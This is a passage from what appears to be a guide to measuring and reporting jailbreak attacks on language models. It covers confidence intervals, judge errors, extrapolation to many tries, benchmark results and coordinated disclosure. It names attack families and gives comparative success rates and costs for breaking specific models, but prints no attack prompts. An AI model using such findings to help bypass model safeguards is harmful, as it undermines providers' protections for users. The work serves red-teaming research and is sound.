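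Whether the handicap is unfair depends on the attacker. If the threat model allows only five queries, an attack that needs 25 is worse for that attacker. If the threat model sets no fixed budget, the evaluator can let each attack use its own settings and plot its success rate against the resources it uses. Fang and colleagues plot success against the average number of tokens per request. PAIR and GTA had high success rates but used far more tokens than ReNeLLM and two other attacks with competitive rates. But the plot has only one point for each attack, so it can't show how PAIR would do with a tenth of the tokens.

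To compare the two attacks fairly, the evaluator has to configure each one separately for each budget. With five answers per request, the rewriting attack could run as one search of five rounds, five searches of one round or something in between. The evaluator would choose the best arrangement before the final test, and would try the same number of configurations for DeepInception.

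## Working out the margin of error

Suppose two attacks have had the same goals, attempt budget and judge. Attack A succeeds on 12 of 50 goals and attack B on 18, so their success rates are 24% and 36%. Another 50 goals of the same kind would probably have given different counts. The margin of error estimates how far a measured rate is likely to be from the rate over all such goals. If the evaluator drew the n goals independently and measured a rate p,

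margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n).

For attack A, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.24 × 0.76 ÷ 50), or 12 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 12% to 36%. If the evaluator repeated the whole test many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way should contain the true rate. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends printing the standard error, which is the margin before multiplying by 1.96, beside every score.

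The interval covers only random variation in which goals the evaluator drew and how the target answered. It leaves out differences between services and the bias from reporting the best of many variants. It also leaves out the judge's mistakes, unless the evaluator accounts for them.

The formula relies on the central limit theorem, which states that averages of large samples roughly follow a normal curve. Jailbreak tests are often too small for this approximation to be accurate. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) reports that in simulated tests with 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The paper recommends the Wilson interval, which standard statistical software provides, or a simple Bayesian interval. For attack A, the Wilson interval runs from 14% to 37%.

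### No successes at all

The usual formula is least reliable when an attack never works in testing. With p = 0, it gives a margin of error of zero, as if the evaluator had proved that the attack can't succeed.

If an attack's true success rate is r, the chance that it fails on all of 100 independent goals is (1 − r)¹⁰⁰. This chance falls to 5% when r is 2.95%, so a true rate of about 3% is still plausible after zero successes on 100 goals. After zero successes on n goals, the upper limit on the true rate at 95% confidence is about 3 ÷ n. Ruling out a rate above 1% therefore takes about 300 goals without a success, and ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000.

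This 3% is a one-sided bound. The two-sided exact (Clopper–Pearson) interval has an upper limit of 3.6%, and Bowyer and colleagues consider such intervals wider than necessary in practice.

A judge that misses successes raises the upper bound on the true success rate. FAR.AI's judge missed 23.6% of successes, and at that rate the 2.95% bound for zero counted successes would rise to 2.95% ÷ 0.764, or 3.9%. The tries also have to cover different goals. A hundred failed tries at a single goal limit the success rate for that goal to 3% per try, but provide almost no information about the others.

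### Is B really better than A?

Attack B leads by 12 points. If the two attacks ran on separate sets of goals, both rates could be off, and the margin for the gap combines their errors:

1.96 × √(0.24 × 0.76 ÷ 50 + 0.36 × 0.64 ÷ 50) = 18 points.

The true gap could therefore be anything from a 6-point lead for A to a 30-point lead for B.

Running both attacks on the same goals usually allows a more precise comparison, because neither attack can get easier goals by chance. Suppose the results were as follows.

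| | B succeeds | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A succeeds | 10 goals | 2 goals |
| A fails | 8 goals | 30 goals |

The 40 goals on which the attacks agree don't help to decide which is better. On the other ten, B wins eight to two. If the attacks were equally good, each of these ten goals would be like a coin toss, and the chance of a split at least this uneven in either direction is

p = 2 × (45 + 10 + 1) ÷ 1,024 = 0.11,

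where 45, 10 and 1 are the numbers of ways to get eight, nine and ten heads. Equally good attacks would produce such a result about one time in nine, so it is weak evidence that B is better. It isn't evidence that they are equal either.

Miller uses an approximate version of the paired comparison, which takes the difference between the two scores on each goal and finds the standard error of those differences. Here it gives a gap of 12 points, with a margin of error of 12 points and a p-value of about 0.05. The exact test is somewhat cautious, but it is the safer choice with only ten informative goals.

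With four times as many goals and the same proportions, B would win 32 of 40 disagreements. The exact p-value would drop to about 0.0002, and the margin of error to 6 points.

The two success rates alone don't determine the paired result. If A and B had disagreed on 22 goals, with B succeeding on 14 and A on 8, the rates would still be 24% for A and 36% for B, but p would be 0.29.

Nguyen and colleagues tested eight attacks on 50 goals per model, and say they don't claim that the differences between attacks are statistically significant. That caution is justified for many of the differences. On Vicuna, in-context examples scored 44% and GCG 34% under their rubric judge, a 10-point gap with an unpaired margin of error of 19 points. The number of comparisons adds to the problem, because eight attacks make 28 pairs. If all eight were equally good, a test with a 5% false alarm rate would find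 1.4 "significant" differences on average. The simplest remedy is to divide the threshold by the number of pairs, which lowers it from 0.05 to 0.0018.

### Twenty tries are not twenty goals

Some goals are easy and others nearly impossible, so after a few tries at a goal, an evaluator can often guess how the rest will go. If the evaluator tries 50 goals 20 times each, putting n = 1,000 into the formula therefore gives a margin of error that is far too small. With an average success rate of 30% per try, that margin would be 2.8 points.

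The within-goal correlation, ρ, measures how alike the tries at one goal are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than tries at different goals, and 1 if every try at a goal has the same result. With n goals and m tries at each, the responses carry as much information about the average rate as

n × m ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. If ρ is 0.5, the 1,000 responses are worth 1,000 ÷ 10.5, or about 95, and the correct margin is 9 points. Going from 20 tries per goal to 200 would raise the 95 only to 99.5, and no number of tries could raise it above 100. Spending the original 1,000 queries on 100 goals with 10 tries each would give 182.

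The evaluator can get the margin right without knowing ρ by calculating each goal's success rate and treating those 50 rates as the data, as Miller recommends. For an attack success rate with K = 20, each goal has a single yes-or-no result, so n is 50.

Whether more tries can shrink the margin further depends on what the evaluator wants to estimate. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, which announced a technical report in February 2026, distinguishes a model's accuracy on the fixed questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. In the example above, the margin is 9 points if the 50 goals stand for a wider population, but 2 points if the evaluator cares only about those 50 goals. Both are legitimate, but "this attack works on 30% of harmful requests" is a claim about the wider population, so it requires the 9-point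 margin.

Using data from 22 language models, NIST also tried statistical models that estimate each question's difficulty along with each system's ability. These gave narrower intervals for the wider population than averaging did, but they rely on more assumptions.

The goals themselves can come in groups. DROP, a reading test, has several questions about each passage, and the standard error tripled when Miller accounted for this grouping. A jailbreak set with two dozen versions of one request has the same problem. Miller's correction treats each group as a unit, but Bowyer and colleagues found that the corrected intervals are also too narrow in small tests. They prefer a Bayesian model with a separate success rate for each group.

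An attack can also create a group. If it computes one suffix and adds it to every request, all the results depend on how well that computation happened to turn out. The evaluator has to run the computation several times, because adding more requests doesn't reduce the error from relying on a single run.

### From a few tries to thousands

An attacker may be able to make far more tries than the evaluator, and the average success rate per try isn't enough to predict how many goals the attacker will achieve. If every goal has a 1% chance of success per try, 100 tries at each will succeed on 63% of the goals. If half the goals have a 2% chance and the rest have none, the average is still 1%, but 100 tries at each will succeed on only 43%.

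Extrapolating each goal's own measured rate would not solve this. A goal with a 0.5% chance of success per try has about a 61% chance of showing no successes in 100 tries. The evaluator would record its rate as zero and predict that 1,000 tries would all fail, when at least one would almost certainly succeed.

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* measured the size of this error. For 12 combinations of attack, model and judge, it used 100 tries on each of 159 requests to predict the success rate for 1,000 tries. Extrapolating each request's own rate gave too low a figure for 11 of the 12 combinations and was off by 12.0 points on average, compared with 1.7 points for the paper's own method.

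That method fits a beta distribution to the requests' chances of success. One of the fitted numbers, α, describes how quickly the remaining failures disappear. If n tries leave a share F of the requests unbroken, then N tries should leave about

F × (n ÷ N)^α.

Suppose 100 tries break 60% of the requests and α is 0.3. With 1,000 tries, the unbroken share should fall from 40% to 40% × 0.1^0.3, or 20%, so the predicted success rate is 80%. If α could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.4, the predicted rate ranges from 75% to 84%.

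The formula assumes that the share of requests that remain unbroken always shrinks towards zero, so it overestimates success at large budgets if the model will never answer some requests. It also predicts success as the judge scores it, including the judge's mistakes. For one attack on one model, the measured success rate after 1,000 tries was 98% with one judge and 88% with another. On a hosted service, the prediction also assumes that the provider won't change the system or ban the attacker before the thousandth try.

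Some failures appear only after thousands of tries. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five open models without any jailbreak. They first took one answer to each request, always using the most likely next word, and then 10,000 answers with ordinary random sampling.

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, 1 answer each | Requests with at least one, 10,000 answers each |
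|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4 look almost equally safe in the first column but very different in the second. But the figures in the second column may be too high, because even a very rare judging error can produce a false success across 10,000 answers.

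Angell and colleagues can estimate such rare events with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. They alter the model internally so that it misbehaves more often, sample from the altered version, and weight each answer based on how likely the original model was to produce it. The method requires access to the model's parameters, so an outsider can't use it on a hosted service.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) instead forecasts how likely the worst of many different requests is to produce a harmful answer. The paper estimates this chance for each test request and fits a trend to the ten highest estimates. Under that trend, the natural logarithm of the highest chance shrinks toward zero by a constant factor with every tenfold increase in the number of requests. Suppose the worst of 100 requests has a 0.1% chance of producing the harmful answer and the worst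 of 1,000 has a 1% chance. The logarithm has shrunk by a third, from −6.9 to −4.6. Another tenfold increase would shrink it to −3.1, so the worst of 10,000 requests should have about a 4.6% chance.

Forecasts of the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 requests, based on tests of up to 1,000, were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. These forecasts are rough, but those from a simpler method were too low 72% of the time. Most of the experiments read the probabilities directly from the model. An evaluator who sees only text needs tens of thousands of tries per request to measure a chance of one in 10,000. The forecasts also assume that future requests will resemble the tested ones, but a determined attacker would try to send different ones.

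### Adding the judge's uncertainty

Suppose a judge counts successes in 30% of 200 responses, one for each of 200 goals. It catches 90% of real successes (TPR = 0.9) and wrongly counts 10% of failures (FPR = 0.1). The correction for judge error gives

(0.30 − 0.10) ÷ (0.90 − 0.10) = 25%.

The raw rate has a margin of error of 6.4 points. Dividing by 0.8 to correct the rate also increases the margin, to 8 points. This margin assumes the judge's error rates are known exactly, and it would be wider if it included the uncertainty in them.

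The evaluator will usually have estimated them from a limited number of human labels. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a formula that includes this uncertainty. If a is the corrected rate, and people have labelled s real successes and f real failures, the squared standard error is

[raw × (1 − raw) ÷ n + (1 − a)² × FPR × (1 − FPR) ÷ f + a² × TPR × (1 − TPR) ÷ s] ÷ (TPR − FPR)².

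With 50 labelled successes and 50 labelled failures, the margin grows from 8 points to 11. Testing more responses could not bring it below 8 points, because the 100 labels alone would leave a margin that large.

The labelled failures matter more here because most of the 200 responses are failures, so the judge has more chances to misclassify one. Labelling 75 failures and 25 successes would reduce the margin slightly, to 10.8 points. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling about ten of each first and using the results to decide how to divide the rest. The evaluator can only aim for such a split, because they don't know which responses are successes until they label them.

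When an evaluator corrects two attacks' rates separately and each rate has a margin of 11 points, their difference has a margin of about 16. Fiedler warns that when two attacks are nearly tied, a small bias left after the correction can put the wrong one ahead. Fiedler also recommends stating which sources of randomness an interval covers, since "±8 points" and "±11 points" can both describe the same test.

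### Choosing the number of goals and tries

The evaluator should start from the smallest difference that would matter. To detect a true gap of δ between two attacks 80% of the time, with a 5% false alarm rate, a paired test needs roughly

n = 7.85 × V ÷ δ²

goals, where V is the variance of the difference between the attacks' scores on a goal. If each attack gets one yes-or-no result per goal, V is the share of goals on which they disagree, minus δ². With disagreement on 20% of goals and a 12-point gap, V is 0.186 and the test needs about 100 goals. Separate sets of goals would take about 225 for each attack. A 5-point gap would need about 620 goals even with pairing, while 50 goals can reliably detect only gaps of about 16 points or more. The exact test needs slightly more goals in each case.

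In Miller's example with V = 1/9, detecting a 3-point difference requires 969 questions. In another of his examples, with 198 questions, collecting ten answers per question instead of one reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. Using the same total number of answers to cover 1,980 questions once each would reduce it to 4.2 points.

New goals are therefore better than repeats, but they also cost more, because someone has to write each one and check it against the provider's policy. For estimating the average success rate per try, the most efficient number of tries per goal is

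√(cost of a goal ÷ cost of a try × (1 − ρ) ÷ ρ).

If adding a goal uses as much of the budget as nine tries and ρ is 0.5, this gives three tries per goal. The table shows what a budget equivalent to 1,200 tries would cover.

| Tries per goal | Goals | Equivalent independent responses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 120 |
| 3 | 100 | 150 |
| 20 | 41 | 78 |

This applies only to the average per try. If the threat model allows the attacker 20 tries, the evaluator has to run 20 tries on each goal, or extrapolate from fewer and report the uncertainty. A small pilot on separate goals can give rough estimates of ρ and of how often the attacks disagree.

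Official guidance supports this kind of planning but does not yet cover attacks. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* in 2026. It recommends calculating the number of items in advance, running several trials per item and reporting uncertainty, but it excludes adversarial testing. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until March 2026 on a draft guide that also covers benchmarks, not attacks.

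The network suggests using 70–80% of the items for tuning and the rest for the final measurement, though it notes that the absolute number of items matters more than the percentage. This rule of thumb would be a poor fit for most jailbreak tests. With 200 goals, it would leave 40 to 60 for the final measurement, and a 30% success rate measured on 50 goals has a margin of error of 13 points. It makes more sense to set aside enough goals for the final test first and tune on what remains.

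The evaluator should also fix the number of goals before seeing any results. Someone who tests for a difference after each quarter of the goals, and stops as soon as p falls below 0.05, will find a false difference about 13% of the time instead of 5%. To be able to stop early, the evaluator can use a stricter threshold for every test, such as 0.0125 for four tests.

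## Reporting the result, and what to withhold

Even a carefully calculated margin of error is of little use to someone who doesn't know which version of a service the evaluator tested, when, or with how many tries per goal. Most of this information takes almost no effort to record during a test, and much of it can't be recovered later. Deciding how much of the attack itself to disclose is harder, because anyone who has enough detail to repeat the test can also misuse the attack.

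### What to record, and why

| Item | Why readers need it |
|---|---|
| Service, pinned version and any model name returned with the answers | A short name can point to a different model a week later |
| Date, time and time zone of every request | Readers can match the results to announced changes, or to busy hours when a router may switch models |
| Access channel, region and account type | The app and the developer interface can have different system prompts and filters |
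| System prompt, temperature, reasoning mode, tools and output limit | Each can affect whether the model complies, and a low output limit can cut an answer off before the harmful part |
| Threat model | The rate applies only to the attacker it describes |
| Source of the goals, and any goals left out | Dropping difficult goals raises the rate |
| Every target and attack variant tried, including abandoned ones | The best of 20 equally good variants looks better than it is |
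| Tries per goal, and how their results combine into one | 30% within one try is a much bigger risk than 30% within 100 |
| Calls to the target, flagged calls, helper calls, tokens, money and working hours | Different attackers run short of different things |
| Judge's version, instructions and error rates for each attack and target | Readers can correct the rate |
| Success of plain requests with the same number of tries | The difference is what the attack added |
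| Drift checks, with their dates and results | A rate that spans a change averages two systems |
| Numbers of refusals, blocks, errors and goals never tried | Readers can recalculate the rate under a different rule |

Evaluators often leave out the access channel, although it can change the result. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, where the system prompt includes safety instructions, than through the developer interface without a system prompt. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting flaws in AI products. Developers said that to fix a flaw they need to know the model, version, access channel and, because laws differ between countries, the location. Most of the systems collect only the model's name or leave the other details to a free-text box.

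The resources an attack uses can be as informative as its success rate. The *JailbreakBench* results in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) include the average number of queries and tokens each attack used. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* also estimates the cost in dollars. It reports finding no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300. These estimates depend on how thoroughly FAR.AI searched for attacks. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) mentions a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. Both reports can be true if that jailbreak cost more than $14,000 or used a method FAR.AI hadn't tried.

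### Requests that never got an answer

Suppose an evaluator plans to test 200 goals from a single account. The attack succeeds on 60, the model refuses 70, a filter blocks 30, and 10 produce only timeouts or server errors, even after retries. The provider bans the account before the evaluator can try the last 30.

| Goals left out of the calculation | Calculation | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 ÷ 200 | 30% |
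| The 30 never tried | 60 ÷ 170 | 35% |
| Those and the 10 with errors | 60 ÷ 160 | 38% |
| Those and the 30 blocked by the filter | 60 ÷ 130 | 46% |

Goals blocked by the filter count as failures because the filter is part of the target. An attacker would not achieve the 46% figure against the service, but it could still help the provider because it describes how the model behaves once a request has passed the filter.

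Server errors are harder to classify, because the server might be overloaded or a filter might be blocking the request and returning a generic error. Overload is unrelated to the attack, so the evaluator should retry those requests under a rule fixed in advance, such as three retries spread over a day. To check for blocking, the evaluator can send harmless requests of the same length at the same times. If 5% of attack requests and 0.5% of harmless ones end in errors, most of the errors on attack requests are probably blocks and should count as failures.

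Whether the 30 goals after the ban count as failures or missing data depends on how many accounts the threat model allows. If they are missing data and the 10 errors count as failures, the success rate is between 30%, if none of the 30 would have worked, and 45%, if all of them would have. If the evaluator ran the goals in random order, the 35% from the 170 completed goals is a reasonable estimate.

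A language model judge can also leave gaps in the results by refusing to assess a very harmful answer. Dropping that answer would remove the kind of success the test is meant to find, so a person should assess it instead.

Some services answer a risky request with a different model. Claude Fable 5 can fall back to the older Claude Opus 4.8, which has complicated ordinary capability tests. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis saw the fallback on roughly 8% of tasks and included the older model's answers in a blended score. Another firm, Vals AI, published two scores, one with the fallback answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure. An attack that gets a forbidden answer from Opus 4.8 after a fallback has beaten the service but not Fable 5, so two scores would suit attack tests as well.

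### Rewriting an overclaim

The claim "Our attack breaks commercial model X with 90% success" could rest on a test in which the evaluator chose 60 requests about fraud and malware and allowed 20 tries at each. An input filter blocked every try at 10 of the requests, so the evaluator dropped them. An automated judge counted successes on 45 of the remaining 50, which gives the 90%.

Two people then read all the answers. They found that 9 of the 45 successes were useless and that the judge had missed none. The attack therefore succeeded on 36 of the 60 requests. The evaluator had also sent each request 20 times without the attack, and 6 of the 60 got a useful answer. An honest version of the claim would be:

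> In tests of version X-2026-02 from 4 to 6 May 2026, the attack got useful answers to 36 of 60 requests about fraud and malware within 20 tries each (60%, 95% interval 47–71%), compared with 6 of 60 for plain requests.

The account type, region, judge and drift checks can go in the next sentence or a table. The revised claim omits "breaks" because the word suggests that the model has no defences left. It gives the dates and version number instead of "commercial model X", which would also have covered the provider's chat app and every later release.

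A vague claim about a well-known model can lead to an argument that outsiders can't settle. Someone claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 shortly after its launch in June 2026, and SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that Anthropic denied the result was a real jailbreak. Unless both sides accept a definition of success and can examine the same saved answers, they may simply mean different things by "jailbreak."

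### How developers report their own tests

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is more informative about repeated attempts than many research papers. For attackers that adapt over a conversation, OpenAI plots worst-case results by number of attempts, and the model passes at n attempts only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. OpenAI also tests a fixed set of jailbreak prompts and gives 95% confidence intervals. Half of those prompts come from an attacker model that OpenAI didn't use to generate training data, which helps show whether the model can refuse more than familiar attacks. A change log at the top of the card records corrections, including one to the health scores after OpenAI found a misconfigured test.

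All the jailbreak tests in the card run on the model alone, without the classifiers that protect the public service. OpenAI states this clearly, but it means the section gives no success rate for the complete service. The section also gives no error rates for the judge. An outsider who measures a lower success rate on ChatGPT hasn't contradicted the card, and that rate may not apply to a customer whose access has different safeguards.

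The card reports two measures of resistance to prompt injection. In OpenAI's tests of indirect attacks, the average share of attacks resisted per query rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. The security company Gray Swan tested a version with safeguards on, using 1,810 selected attacks, and estimated an attack success rate of 8.5% within 15 attempts per scenario, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The failure rates of 0.21% and 8.5% come from tests with different attacks, and only Gray Swan's test allows repeated attempts. OpenAI also reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests. The remaining 8.5% is unrelated to the Gray Swan figure.

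The choice of prompts can change a developer's figures just as much. For its earlier GPT-5.2 card, OpenAI removed the StrongREJECT examples on which all its models had been consistently safe. This makes differences between models easier to see, but it also raises the failure rate. If a model fails on 20 of 1,000 prompts, removing 800 that no model failed on would raise the rate from 2% to 10%. The result can't be compared with another developer's score on the full set.

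A summary can omit the unit of a success rate. Digital Applied (2026), a marketing firm, gives a 0.41% success rate for adaptive prompt injection against Fable 5 in coding tasks, with the note "200 attempts/scenario". This leaves unclear whether the attack succeeded in 0.41% of attempts or 0.41% of scenarios. If the rate is per attempt, and every attempt had the same independent chance of success, 200 attempts would break 56% of the scenarios (1 − 0.9959²⁰⁰). That share would be lower if some scenarios were much easier than others, but it could still be far above 0.41%.

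Anthropic says that Claude Mythos 5, on which Fable 5 is based, had the best result yet on a Gray Swan prompt-injection benchmark. OpenAI also uses Gray Swan, so these tests could become a common way to compare the two developers' models if both used the same attacks, number of attempts and safeguards, and said so.

### Eight open models, tested and partly disclosed

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, released in October 2026, shows how much an evaluator can explain while keeping the attacks secret. MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops benchmarks, tested eight models whose weights anyone can download, three with up to 31 billion parameters and five with more. It chose them mainly by recent downloads, with at most one per company in each size class.

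The test used 264 requests, 24 in each of 11 categories of harm. To choose them, MLCommons ran about 12,000 prompts on 12 models and kept those that at least two models had answered unsafely. It ranked these by how many models had answered safely, and two people picked the final set from the top 75 in each category. The set is therefore not a random sample of harmful requests. Each model received the requests both plain and under known single-message attacks. MLCommons ran twelve attacks but analysed only eleven, because of a problem with its judge on the twelfth.

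| Category of harm | Unsafe, plain | Unsafe, under attack | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.56% | 16.67% | +15.11 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65% | 17.85% | +14.20 |
| Child sexual exploitation | 5.21% | 14.78% | +9.57 |
| Hate | 17.71% | 21.79% | +4.08 |
| Sexual content | 20.31% | 17.67% | −2.64 |
| All 11 categories | 11.08% | 18.65% | +7.57 |

The attacks had the largest effect where the models had been most careful. But the rate of unsafe answers about violent crimes without an attack is not very precise, because it is based on only 3 out of 192 answers (24 requests to each of eight models). Role-play and templates produced unsafe answers 35.7% of the time, compared with 12.0% to 14.9% for encoding tricks and small changes to the wording.

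The overall increase of 7.57 points was spread very unevenly across models. On average, the three smaller models worsened by about 21 points and the five larger ones barely changed. Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6 even gave fewer unsafe answers under attack. They may have recognised the attacks, failed to understand the disguised requests, or given harmful answers in a form the judge couldn't read. MLCommons says it can't tell from its results which explanation is right, and only the first would mean the models are robust.

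The average increase fell from 19.8 points in version 0.5 to 7.57 in the later release, but this doesn't show that models have become safer, because MLCommons changed the models, requests, attacks and judge. MLCommons also published the *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* results without model names, so nobody outside the organization could compare the same models across the two releases.

The judge is the weakest part of the benchmark. MLCommons says the judge's error rates are above its target, and those error rates also don't fit the main results. A judge that wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe answers would have produced unsafe rates much higher than 11.08% and 18.65%, and the usual correction for judge error would make both estimates negative.

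The most likely reason is that the answers people labelled to check the judge were harder to judge than the benchmark's answers, with fewer plain refusals. The 859 labelled answers were based on only 15 requests and included none from two of the twelve attacks. One person labelled all but 40. Readers therefore can't use the published error rates to correct the published results. MLCommons advises against treating its percentages as precise.

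MLCommons also discloses a mistake that an outsider would have had trouble finding. One of the attacks used a version of Qwen 2.5 7B to write its prompts, and the same model was among those tested. This may have made the model look more vulnerable than it is. MLCommons noticed the overlap after running the test and kept the results, with an explanation.

### What MLCommons kept back

MLCommons published each model's overall grade and its change under attack. It also published results by category of harm and by type of attack, both for all models combined, along with the scoring rules and the judge's error rates. It withheld the names of the specific attacks, the altered prompts, the code, and the judge's component models and instructions. Authorised reviewers can see these.

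MLCommons also withheld each model's results by category of harm, giving accuracy as the main reason. On the advice of a member organisation, it decided to publish such sensitive results only with margins of error, and it couldn't calculate adequate ones. Its judge returns only "violating" or "non-violating", with no measure of confidence, so the margins would have covered sampling error but not the judge's mistakes. Each category also had only 24 requests, so a single answer changes a model's raw violation rate by more than 4 percentage points. Apart from accuracy, a table showing which model gives the most help with weapons would be useful to someone choosing a model to misuse.

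Later releases may report some categories in more detail than others. For indiscriminate weapons, MLCommons expects never to publish anything more detailed than combined results. For child sexual exploitation, it expects to publish each model's results, because child-safety experts said that organisations working against such exploitation could use them.

Testing open models avoided much of the trouble with changing services, since anyone who saves a model's weights can run the same model years later. But MLCommons ran the models through the hosting company Together AI, which changed its catalogue soon after the selection, and two of the ten chosen models dropped out. To get the full benefit of open weights, an evaluator has to download them and record exactly which file and software the test used.

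### Public attacks or controlled access

*JailbreakBench*, by contrast, favors disclosure. Its developers complained that many jailbreak results were impossible to reproduce because researchers withheld their prompts, used closed code or tested commercial services that kept changing. The developers made their benchmark open source and, according to MLCommons, expect anyone who submits an attack to publish the prompts.

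Publishing the test requests and the attack itself helps other researchers catch errors and rerun the evaluation more reliably. Chouldechova and colleagues could show that many test requests broke no policy only because they could read the requests. Fang and colleagues found that an attack rebuilt from a written description alone can work much less well than the original.

Published prompts make it easier for a criminal to copy an attack, although this matters less if the attack is already well known. Providers can block the exact prompts or train on them. This protects users from people who copy the published version, but the model's score on the benchmark will then improve more than its resistance to new attacks. Publishing the judge causes a similar problem, since a developer could train a model to satisfy the judge rather than follow the underlying rule.

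Controlled access reduces these risks but requires trust in whoever holds the files. So far, the outside checks MLCommons describes include a review of the attack code by one of its own members. The paper lists Google DeepMind among its authors' employers, and two of the eight models are Google's. Nothing suggests this affected the results, but it is a good reason to want a reviewer with no connection to MLCommons or the companies whose models it tests.

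An evaluator can combine the two approaches:

- Publish the protocol, the harmless controls, the scoring rules and the counts of every outcome.
- Preserve every input and output with its time and settings, in a form that nobody can quietly edit. The evaluator can publish a cryptographic hash of the files, a short code that would change if anyone altered them.
- Let reviewers judge a random sample of the saved answers. This checks the scoring without anyone having to repeat the attack.
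- Ask an independent team to rerun part of the test from its own accounts. This can reveal mistakes that the saved files can't, such as an undisclosed setting or an account with unusual permissions.

For a hosted service, the rerun has to happen soon, because once the provider changes the service, a failed rerun no longer shows that the original result was wrong.

### Telling the provider before the public

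The usual order comes from software security, where researchers report a flaw privately and give the company time to fix it. For an attack on a hosted AI service, the steps are:

1. Save the evidence and have a second person confirm a few of the successes.
2. Notify the provider privately, with enough detail to reproduce the problem and a proposed publication date. If the attack works on other services, notify those providers too.
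3. Wait for a fix. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that a few months was the norm in cybersecurity.
4. Retest with both the saved inputs and newly built ones, in case the provider has blocked only the examples it received.
5. Publish the dated success rates from before and after the fix, without any details that would still help an attacker.

If the evaluator notifies the provider early, the provider may fix the flaw before an independent team can rerun the attack. When the attack gives real help with something like a chemical weapon, the evaluator should notify the provider immediately, even though the rerun may then fail. For a minor flaw, it is easier to justify waiting a few days so that another team can confirm the result.

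Delaying publication helps less with open models, because a developer can improve the next release but can't repair copies already downloaded. The details of an attack may therefore remain dangerous long after publication. MLCommons gave the developers 14 days' notice of its results, which was enough time to respond but hardly enough to retrain a model.

The main difficulty is often finding someone to notify. Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote in August 2026 that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Both companies' programmes for chemical, biological and nuclear risks require researchers to apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement, and Anthropic's programme bars them from discussing even fixed jailbreaks without the company's consent. An evaluator who signs may never be able to publish and may not be free to warn other providers. Anthropic's newer programme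 for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 is much more open, letting anyone take part without signing an agreement, publish once the timing is settled and report the same attack elsewhere.

Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from any vulnerability programmes they run. SpaceXAI directs jailbreak reports to an email address. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent that address evidence of a universal jailbreak, including answers about building a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave have an interest in the subject, since they are campaigning for better reporting channels and Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers. But the published programme rules they quote support much of their case.

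Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI so that a researcher could write a single report for all affected companies. Reporting to each company separately can be slow, since the forms they found had from 7 to 53 fields. Only 3 of the 12 systems they surveyed accept anonymous reports. At the launch in July, FLARE-AI could deliver reports to only a few organisations, according to Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*. It can send reports to CERT/CC, which has coordinated the disclosure of software flaws since 1988. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, CERT/CC staff review the reports, arrange disclosure with the affected companies where justified, and can give a flaw a public identification number. This route is probably the best option for an evaluator whose emails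 go unanswered.

### What the law and the terms of service allow

Having an account with a provider doesn't necessarily give an evaluator permission to attack the service. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that trying to obtain harmful answers violates developers' usage policies, and that the legal protections in security programmes may not apply because those programmes often exclude jailbreaks. OpenAI, for example, invites good-faith reports of security vulnerabilities, but an evaluator should check the programme's rules before assuming it covers a jailbreak test.

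These limits affect which systems researchers test. The first full release of the MLCommons benchmark excludes closed models, including commercial ones that many people use every day. MLCommons left them out partly because their terms might prohibit adversarial testing and because it wanted to keep its prompts away from the providers. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (2024) that the implicit threat of an account ban discourages independent safety research. In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (March 2025), Longpre and Appel called on developers to protect outside researchers, citing a paper with 34 authors.

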